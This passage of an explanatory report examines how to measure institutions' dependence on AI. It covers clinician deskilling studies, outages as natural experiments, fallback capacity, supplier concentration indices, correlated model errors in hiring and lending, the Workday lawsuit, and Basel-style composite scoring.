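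In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centers switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

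The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the effect.

Busier doctors or a different mix of patients, rather than loss of skill, could account for some of the drop. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

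Much of the fall also came from a few doctors. The rate for the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centers with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, which can happen when a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate on AI-on days was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, one would expect their rate with AI to be at least as high as before. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully even with the AI on.

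van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the drop but prefer to call it "skill reallocation". On their account, doctors practice less at what the tool does reliably and give more attention to other things, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. For fallback capacity, the distinction makes little difference on the day of an outage, because the patient gets a worse examination either way.

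In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating". They also cited research on aviation, where too much automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested the hypothesis differently in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

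| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

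Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish design is the better guide to a sudden outage, which interrupts regular use, and the Norwegian design to a permanent withdrawal.

Okumura and colleagues found that adenoma detection without AI held steady in Japan, and that doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve. Their three-year study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), placed AI in half of the examination rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients. Over three years, however, doctors could have improved for other reasons.

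A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers than those using it. It suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of quality, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a dangerous one. A hospital testing how well its doctors work without AI should count serious findings separately.

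Together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy look unlikely, but a temporary loss remains quite possible. Evidence about other work is more limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, appraises only the Polish study on this question. Outside medicine, Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites a study of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Similar tests of loan officers and recruiters would be useful, because their work differs from both searching a video image and answering customers.

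### Outages as natural experiments

Institutions seldom switch off a system that works, but outages can serve as natural experiments. If the timing of an outage is unrelated to how much work people had that day, researchers can compare what people did during the outage with what they did at similar times when the system was working. Wu's registry lists 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 that researchers could draw on.

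*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on the chatbot. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that they found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. They also checked news reports to make sure no other services had failed at the same times.

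Trading volume fell during the ChatGPT outages. In articles for the researchers' own university, Chong puts the drop at roughly 10% of average volume and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news and for those with more short-term institutional shareholders. It began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders.

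This is good evidence that some investors' trading depended on ChatGPT in the short run, but weaker evidence about whether they could have decided without it. An investor who could easily have read a company's accounts unaided may have preferred to wait an hour for the chatbot to return, and in the trading data that looks the same as being unable to decide. The study also doesn't measure how well individual investors decided without ChatGPT. And a 6% drop in volume doesn't mean that 6% of investors depended on it, since a few large funds could account for most of the change.

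A longer interruption makes waiting less attractive. In 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians issued relatively fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. This comparison strengthens the design because news about a company would have affected both groups.

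Outages can also reveal which part of the work needs AI. Wu studied automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of operators releasing new programs fell to about two-thirds of the normal level, then rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as before. Similarly, if a lender's engineers use a chatbot to write its credit software, a day's outage might prevent them from updating the software without affecting the lender's loan decisions.

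A lender could do a similar analysis with its own records. Suppose it normally makes 400 decisions an hour but makes only 60 an hour during a two-hour outage. It keeps 15% of its volume and falls 680 decisions behind. If it makes 680 more decisions than usual over the next two days, the outage delayed decisions without preventing them. To measure quality, experts could re-examine a random sample of the decisions made during the outage. The lender would have to watch for outages caused by heavy demand, because a busy hour isn't comparable with an ordinary one.

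Long computer outages at hospitals and courts provide little evidence about how much they depend on AI. In May 2021 Ireland's health service shut down its computer systems after a ransomware attack, and in October 2023 a cyberattack forced most Kansas state courts back to paper filing. Staff lost access to their records or filing systems along with any AI tools, so nobody could isolate the effect of losing the AI.

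Regulators may already have records of AI outages at banks without being able to identify them. Many financial authorities collect reports of operational incidents, but the Financial Stability Board notes that it can be hard to tell which incidents involve AI. Adding fields to the reporting form for the name of the failed AI system and the number of hours it was down would largely solve this.

### Switching the system off on purpose

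Many hospitals run downtime drills, in which staff act as if the electronic record had failed. They switch to paper charts and phone in their orders while an organizer notes what goes wrong. These drills also remove any AI tool built into the record, such as the Epic Deterioration Index, but they don't test what happens when only the AI stops. That failure could be harder to notice, because a lack of alerts could also mean that every patient is stable.

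Financial regulators set requirements for whole services. British regulators require banks and insurers to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the maximum disruption that is tolerable. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year.

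Such a limit gives firms a pass-or-fail test of fallback capacity. Suppose the lender in the earlier example decides that no applicant should wait more than two days. If it can make 1,000 decisions a day by hand, the longest wait in a three-day outage is 2.7 days, so it fails. It would need to make about 3,330 a day by hand to pass.

These rules cover AI whenever a firm uses it to deliver an important service, but they don't single it out. The authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed prefer technology-neutral rules. A bank can therefore comply by rehearsing the loss of a data center, without testing what its staff would do if only the credit model failed. The Board also found in 2025 that firms appeared to make only limited use of generative AI in critical functions, so there may have been few such systems to test, although conventional credit models are much more established.

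The Polish trial withdrew AI on planned days, although its purpose was to test the software's benefits. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice without AI, in routine work or simulation, and to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They were still recommending this in December 2025, so it was probably not yet standard.

Withdrawing a useful tool can hurt people. A hospital with a warning system like CONCERN, which reduced deaths in its trial, couldn't responsibly switch it off for a week to test how staff manage without it. It could leave the software running but hide the alerts from ward staff, while a separate nurse monitored the alerts and stepped in if a patient was in danger. The hospital would record how many deteriorating patients the ward staff found unaided, and how quickly.

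If managers announce a drill a month ahead, they will probably put extra people on the shift and print the forms in advance, so the drill will overstate what the institution could do on an ordinary night. An unannounced drill gives a more accurate recovery time, but it is easier to justify for loan applications than for intensive care.

### Lenders that never had a manual process

Some institutions have no earlier human performance to compare with. For example, an online lender might have used a model to answer every applicant within ten seconds since it opened. Its staff never had the skill to decide applications manually, so the lender has no fallback capacity by the definition used here, even though none has been lost.

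The lender can still find out what a manual process would require by hiring a few experienced underwriters for a week and giving them a random sample of applications without the model's score. If each application takes 20 minutes, one underwriter can decide 24 in an eight-hour day. Deciding 10,000 a day would take 417 underwriters, more than any lender would keep in reserve.

A more realistic backup is a simple rule, such as approving small loans to existing customers who have never missed a payment and asking everyone else to wait. The lender could apply the rule to last year's applications to see how many it would have approved and how many of those borrowers failed to repay. The repayment figures would cover only loans the lender made.

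If a lender's AI system fails, a backup rule that classifies applicants automatically would let it keep making loans, which is mostly what a financial regulator wants. But under a functional definition that rule is itself AI, so someone worried about human control would say the lender had only swapped one AI system for another. To serve both purposes, the lender could report two figures, one for decisions it could make with any backup and one for decisions people could make alone.

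Many of the 10,000 applications come in because the technology gives an instant answer. If the answer took a week, perhaps only 3,000 customers a day would apply, and the lender would need far fewer than 417 underwriters.

When there is no past to compare with, the best measure is what happens to people when decisions stop. Three days without new online loans would inconvenience most applicants, who could try another lender unless it relied on the same failed system. Losing a model that screens card payments for fraud, which may also have no human alternative, is much more serious. The bank would have to either block payments, leaving customers unable to buy food or fuel, or let them all through unchecked.

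## Reliance on the same few systems and suppliers

Suppose ten lenders each handle a tenth of a country's loan applications, and each lender's AI system fails on 1% of days. If they buy from ten unrelated suppliers, the failures mostly fall on different days, and an applicant who can't get an answer from one lender can try another. If all ten buy from the same supplier, nobody in the country can get an answer on three or four days a year. Each lender's own records would look the same in both cases, because its system fails equally often.

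Shared mistakes have a similar effect. If one lender's model wrongly rejects a borrower, the borrower can usually go to another lender, but if every lender follows the same model, they will all refuse. Measuring concentration therefore requires evidence of which systems would fail together and how often institutions make the same decision about the same person.

### What financial regulators could count

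In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed indicators of reliance on outside AI suppliers. It also surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions about what data they already collect.

| Property | Examples of indicators | What authorities can collect now |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: whether a failure would seriously impair an institution's survival, critical operations or legal duties | Number of critical AI applications from third parties; registers of critical services and their suppliers | A few authorities ask firms, and mostly rely on the firms' own judgment of what is critical |
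| Concentration | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or closely connected suppliers; suppliers' market shares | Several authorities look at which suppliers firms use most often |
| Substitutability: how quickly and cheaply an institution could replace a system or supplier | Cost and time of switching; price and performance of rival services; number of competing suppliers | Prices and test scores are public, but there is little sign that authorities study switching in depth |
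| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI; share of the sector's assets held by firms with such operations | Authorities would have to combine firms' answers about AI with existing financial data |

The indicators are most useful in combination. If many banks share a supplier but could replace it in an hour, its failure would cause only minor disruption. A supplier with fewer customers could be more dangerous if they needed a year to replace it.

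How easily a customer can replace a supplier also depends on how many others try to switch at once. Suppose three suppliers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of a sector's decisions, and the largest fails. The other two would have to double their combined volume to take over its work. A bank that had tested its backup supplier under normal demand might find that the supplier had no room for it after such a failure. The number of competing suppliers doesn't show how much extra work they could take on, so regulators should also ask them about their spare capacity.

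### British figures on suppliers

Some of the best published data come from Britain, where a 2024 survey of financial firms found that third parties had implemented 33% of AI use cases, up from 17% in 2022. Firms rated only about 16% of these third-party uses as highly material, or roughly 5% of all AI use cases. Even that small share could include a bank's main credit model.

The survey also asked firms to name their leading suppliers. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of the names in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. CMS's *BoE/FCA* gives the top three's 2024 share as 73% for cloud computing and 33% for data.

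These percentages are shares of mentions, not market shares. A bank that uses a supplier for all its lending may count no more than one trying out the same supplier's chatbot. The rise from 18% to 44% is large enough to suggest real concentration, but the mix of firms in the survey also changed.

The figures are two years old, and this market changes quickly. The AI Consortium, a forum of British regulators and firms, planned to publish a report in 2026 on risks including reliance on a few model suppliers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

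### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarize concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, they square each supplier's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A supplier with the whole market gives the maximum of 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value, which is about 2.6 in the first example.

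The HHI captures differences that a top-three share misses. If the three suppliers had 98%, 1% and 1%, their combined share would still be 100%, but the index would be 9,606. Britain's 44% also fits a wide range of values. If mentions are treated as market shares, the index for model suppliers could be anywhere from about 650 (if the top three were equal and all the others tiny) to about 1,940 (if one supplier had almost the entire 44%). The regulators could remove this uncertainty by publishing the index, without naming any supplier.

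An HHI also depends on what the shares measure. Suppose supplier A serves nine small lenders that each make 1,000 decisions a year, and supplier B serves one lender that makes 91,000. A has 90% of the market by number of lenders, which gives an HHI of 8,200, while B has 91% by number of decisions, which gives 8,362. The values are almost identical, but a regulator who counted lenders would worry about A when B's system handles most of the decisions. Shares of decisions are the better basis for measuring concentration in systems that make decisions about people.

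### Different products on the same model

If five hiring products each have 20% of the market, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is 2,000. If four of them send résumés to the same language model and the fifth uses another, the models' shares are 80% and 20%, and the index for models is 6,800. If both models run in the same company's data centers, the index for cloud computing is 10,000. An employer choosing among the five products would probably not know which models or data centers they use.

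The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. It considers chips the most concentrated. Some large technology companies operate in several layers, so a bank that buys its cloud service and model separately may still be buying both from one company.

A regulator would need a separate HHI for each layer, which requires a list of the models and clouds each product runs on. The Board suggests that financial firms get this information from their suppliers, but acknowledges that tracing indirect suppliers is among the hardest parts of monitoring. Suppliers can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so each entry should have a date.

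Some models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them on their own computers. The Board notes that this can make a bank less dependent on one provider. Running its own copy protects the bank from an outage at the company that made the model, but banks that run identical copies in the same way will still make the same mistakes.

Court risk tools show even more clearly that institutions can share mistakes without sharing outages. Courts in New Jersey and many counties elsewhere use the Public Safety Assessment, the tool tested in the Dane County trial. Its formula is public and simple enough to work out by hand, so courts can still use it if their computers fail. But if the formula gives too much weight to an old conviction, it does so in every court that uses it.

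A natural first step in measuring hospitals' reliance on the same suppliers is to count how many use each company's electronic record system. Roughly two in five American general hospitals, with more than half of the beds, use Epic's. These figures don't show how much care Epic's deterioration score influences, because hospitals can leave the tool off, set their own alert level or buy a rival product. A better measure would be each model's share of the admissions for which staff use a deterioration score.

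### Being rejected by everyone

Suppose five employers each reject 80% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all five reject 0.8⁵, or 33%, of applicants. If they all follow one model with the same cutoff, all five reject the same 80%.

Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so auditing a single employer would not reveal the difference. An analyst has to follow the same applicants across employers, then divide the share whom every employer rejected by the share expected if decisions were independent. Here the ratio is 80 ÷ 33, or about 2.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance.

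A ratio above 1 can occur even when the employers don't share a model and nobody has made a mistake. Five careful recruiters working independently would all reject an applicant for a surgeon's job who had no medical training. A fairer test is to compare the rate of repeated rejection with the rate when people decide separately, or to use cases where the right answer is known.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed this kind of ratio in 2022 and found that models trained on the same data tended to fail the same individuals. In 2023, Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that every available system failed on the same person or input more often than it would if errors were independent. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to cases that another system already handled correctly, so average accuracy can rise with little improvement for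 the people every system fails.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers that buy from different AI companies might expect independent judgments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on right answers anyway.

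Across 71 models tested on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. Regulators could use the same test to check whether suppliers rely on the same model when they won't disclose which one they use. A match would justify further questions but wouldn't prove that the model is the same.

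Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate real résumés against job descriptions. They then simulated 20 employers that all had the same vacancy and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all 20 had used the same model, 75% would have received none.

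Buying different models therefore helped a great deal, but far more people still went without an interview than if the decisions had been independent. Some of them were presumably poor candidates for that vacancy, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair treatment.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines where the similarity comes from. The researchers tested ten open models from ten organizations, each in a "base" version, trained only to predict text, and a "post-trained" version, which its developer trained further to be useful. The models chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied the name and graduation date on one résumé to suggest a different race, gender or age.

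Post-training made the models better at matching candidates' skills to the job, and also made their choices more alike. The systemic exclusion rate, or how often applicants are rejected by every model, rose from 5.6% for the base models to 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Among the post-trained models, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to choose older applicants, with eight of the ten models becoming less likely to do so.

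An earlier study that Bone and colleagues cite sent fictitious applications to real employers and found that racial discrimination varied widely between companies, so an applicant who met bias at one company had a reasonable chance of avoiding it at the next. A much smaller bias could do more damage if every employer had it.

The ten models were all small enough to run on a single chip, so the best commercial models may not have the same biases. The experiment also made the models choose between two people, while employers usually have far more applicants. It is good evidence that models from unrelated developers can acquire similar biases, but it did not measure how many real applicants this affects.

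### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Some applicants can lose out when employers share a model, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers can also make worse choices overall.

In the basic model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

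Suppose two firms hire from the same pool using the same algorithm, which mistakenly ranks a weak candidate second. The first firm hires the top candidate, and the second firm gets the weak one. If the second firm used its own recruiter instead, it might notice the mistake, because the recruiter would rank the candidates independently. The benefit of this second opinion can outweigh the algorithm's slightly higher accuracy.

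The result requires two conditions. The first concerns two independent rankings, π and σ, that are equally accurate and disagree about who is best. On average, the person ranked first in π must still be better than the person ranked second:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the candidates ranked first and second in π, and σ₁ is the true value of the candidate ranked first in σ. When the first condition holds, the firm that hires second does better with its own ranking than with an equally accurate one that the first firm has already used. The second condition is that a firm does better when its competitor chooses less accurately, because more good candidates are left.

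If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to use whatever the other does. The two hires would still be better on average if both firms used their own recruiters. Neither firm considers that its use of the algorithm leaves weaker candidates for the other.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total quality of the hires is about 4% lower. In another, with three firms and candidates rated from 0 to 1, average quality is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The harm disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than people. For some patterns of error, sharing the algorithm makes no difference, and for others it helps. Testing an algorithm's individual accuracy therefore can't rule out a collective loss, but the theory gives no reason to expect a large one.

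### The case for a shared model

Raghavan has since co-written a paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that is skeptical of many objections to shared algorithms. The paper points out that comparisons like 33% against 80% assume that each employer has a fixed cutoff, which isn't how hiring usually works. If five employers each fill 40 posts, 200 people get jobs whether or not the employers share a model. When the top candidates accept other offers, an employer moves down its list.

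This reply is strong if the concern is how many people end up without work. The choice of model may still affect which people those are, and one model with a severe bias could shut out an entire group. But Hedden and Raghavan show that varied models can also put a group at higher risk, depending on the assumptions made about the models' biases. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single ranking determines the result.

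The reply is less convincing for loans. A lender doesn't have to make a fixed number of loans, so it can refuse everyone whose estimated risk is above a cutoff. If all lenders use the same model and cutoff, people the model wrongly rates as too risky are refused everywhere, because no lender has to move down a list to reach them. The simple example therefore describes credit better than hiring. It doesn't fit bail, because a defendant can't take the same case to five courts.

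A shared accurate model may still be better than several poor ones. Suppose one model wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy borrowers, and five alternatives each wrongly refuse 30%. If all lenders use the accurate model, 2% of good borrowers can't get a loan anywhere. If lenders use the five poor models and the errors are independent, only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, can't get one, but people have to make more applications on average, and those who try only one lender face a 30% chance of a wrong refusal. The five models also need nearly independent errors to leave fewer people without a loan. If just a tenth of each model's wrong refusals fall on people whom all five refuse, 3% of good borrowers can't get a loan, which is more than with the shared model.

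Sharing can also mean pooling information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true quality the firms could estimate only roughly. Firms did worst when they all used one ordinary estimate, better when each used its own, and best when they all used the average of their estimates. Averaging five firms' estimates cuts the typical error by more than half if their errors are independent. The practical obstacle is that competing employers would have to pay for several assessments of each candidate and then share them.

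Competition should limit the damage, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom its rivals' model overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, at most half the value of the best possible outcome is lost. Half would still be a large loss, but they say the loss is much smaller outside extreme cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that, in the kind of hiring market it models, shared rankings don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

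Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that relying on the same hiring system can limit what employers learn about candidates. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rank that person lower, so later recruiters never see them and no one discovers that the low ranking was a mistake. Employers who search in different ways are more likely to give overlooked people a chance. An accuracy test that includes only people who were hired would miss this problem.

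### One hiring supplier's reach

The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* shows how little outsiders know even about a very large supplier. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

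Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the company said in an earlier filing that 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its software tools during the relevant period. That figure would include applications that a recruiter read and turned down, with Workday's software only recording the result, although people sometimes take it as the number that AI rejected.

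Workday's AI features are optional. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off or ignore it, according to Workday's evidence in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The order allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so.

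Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on two filings from November 10, 2026, gives the best indication of how many employers use the features. Workday said that the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations included 112 that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, which means a little under a fifth had enabled one. This share can't be applied to all 11,500 customers because it covers only employers that the plaintiffs happened to mention.

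Workday also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. If so, counting Workday as one supplier would overstate how similar its customers' decisions are, whereas counting five brands that run on one model as five suppliers would understate the similarity.

The case is still some way from a verdict. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and a federal disability claim to proceed in June 2026. Workday has now asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse permission for wider class actions. It argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

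Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. That is weak evidence, because most job applications fail anyway and the features could still have changed how often they failed. A better test would take people who applied to, say, five employers with the same feature on and count how many were rejected by all five, then do the same for similar people and jobs at five employers with the feature off. No single employer could run this test, because each sees only its own applicants, but a supplier with records from thousands of employers might be able to.

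## Combining the indicators into a picture of a sector

A government comparing health care, credit, hiring and the courts would need 20 figures, one for each of the five properties in each sector. Very few are public. In the table, "published" means anyone can look up the figure, "private" means institutions or their suppliers hold the data, and "experiment" means someone has to run a test or find a natural experiment. "Gap" means there is no known public measurement, although an institution may have made one for its own use.

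| Property | Health care | Credit | Hiring | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Private; surveys publish the share of hospitals with AI | Published for larger US mortgage lenders; private for cards and car loans | Private; surveys publish the share of employers with AI | Private, in case files; surveys publish the share of judges who use AI |
| Influence | Experiment; published for radiologists' estimates but not their decisions | Experiment; gap, since no known trial hides the score | Experiment; published for simulated hiring only | Experiment; published for bail in Dane County and Kentucky |
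| Deference | Experiment; published for small groups of doctors | Experiment; gap, though lenders may log overrides | Private; published for 15 companies | Private; published for bail judges in one city |
| Lack of fallback capacity | Experiment; published for colonoscopy | Private, in continuity tests that may not isolate AI | Experiment; gap | Experiment; gap |
| Concentration | Private for AI models; published for record systems | Published in part for British financial firms | Private, in suppliers' customer lists | Gap; many risk tools are publicly known, but there is no known count of decisions by tool |

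Coverage in American mortgage lending is the most complete published figure, and it exists because the law requires lenders to report it. Most of the experiments involved one court, one city or a few dozen doctors, so their results may not hold for the rest of the sector.

Britain has recent figures on concentration among providers. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT, compared with 73% for cloud providers in 2024. The survey covers the whole financial industry, so it is only a rough guide to lending.

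Missing figures are a problem for anyone who wants to combine the properties, because an average of the available figures would measure different things in credit and the courts. The score for credit would mostly reflect coverage and concentration, and the score for the courts would mostly reflect influence and deference.

### One number or several

The simplest approach is to publish the five figures side by side. Readers can then see, for example, that a sector uses AI for nearly everything but could manage without it. But five figures rarely produce a ranking, and a government with 50 inspectors has to decide where to send them. A single index produces a ranking, but its designer must choose how far a low score on one property makes up for a high score on another.

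Suppose an index scores each sector from 0 to 1 on coverage, concentration and lack of fallback capacity, with higher scores meaning more dependence. Sector A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Nearly all its institutions use AI from the same supplier, but they could quickly go back to deciding by hand. Sector B scores 0.6 on all three.

| Formula | Sector A | Sector B | More dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
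| Geometric mean | ∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.43 | 0.60 | B |

The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so one low score pulls the result down sharply. That makes sense if the main worry is a long outage, because good fallback capacity makes the other two properties much less dangerous. It makes less sense if the worry is a hidden error in the shared model, because nobody would know to switch the model off and A's ability to work by hand would be little help. A formula's designer is therefore choosing which kind of failure to guard against, and should say which.

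The ranking also depends on the weights. With the arithmetic mean, B overtakes A if fallback capacity counts for more than 37.5% of the total instead of a third, and few people could confidently defend a weight of 33% over one of 38%.

Measurement error can also change the ranking. Suppose A's score of 0.1 comes from a drill in which staff mishandled 2 of 20 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30. The two geometric means are equal when A's score is 0.27, which is inside that interval, so the drill was too small to show which sector ranks higher, even with an agreed formula.

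Combining the indicators also requires putting different quantities on one scale, and the score depends on the method. Dividing the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 10,000 would give a market with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% a score of 0.38, while using the top three suppliers' combined share would give it a score of 1. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 39% of financial firms' AI systems in Britain in 2026 but 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, and an index could use either figure.

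For these reasons, separate figures are a better default than an index. If a government still wants an index, it should publish all the inputs so others can check whether a different formula would change the ranking.

### How the Basel Committee scores banks

Bank regulators have used an index of this kind for more than a decade. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, uses it to identify the banks whose failure would most damage the world's financial system. These banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains that the index measures how much harm a failure would cause, not how likely it is.

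The score has five categories, each worth 20%:

| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad and liabilities abroad (10% each) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities involving other financial firms, and securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients and payments handled (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) |
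| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in a sample of the world's largest, then multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. They average the indicators within each category, using the weights above, and then average the five categories. A bank with category scores of 300, 100, 150, 200 and 50 has an overall score of 160. The cutoff is 130, so this bank would be on the list. The Committee sorts banks above the cutoff into "buckets" 100 points wide, and banks in higher buckets face larger capital requirements.

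In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. For a bank that would otherwise score 1,000 in the category, the cap lowers the overall score by 100 points, the width of one bucket. A Risk.net analysis, *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, found that the cap had saved JPMorgan and Citigroup from higher capital requirements. The Committee planned to look for a way to remove the cap, but it was still in the rules in August 2026.

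Supervisors can also depart from the score, for instance by adding a bank below the cutoff to the list. The Committee expects this to be rare, and supervisors must document their reasons. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger case to raise it. This seems sensible, since a government might want to protect its own banks or burden their competitors. The Committee reviews the whole method, including the cutoff, every three years.

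A similar method could help identify the AI suppliers whose failure would do the most damage, but it would work badly for tracking a sector over time. Each bank's Basel score is based on its share of a total, so the scores would stay the same if every bank doubled in size. Likewise, a hospital index built this way would show no change if every hospital became twice as dependent on AI. The Basel indicators also come from accounts that banks already keep, whereas measuring influence, and often deference, requires experiments.

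### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

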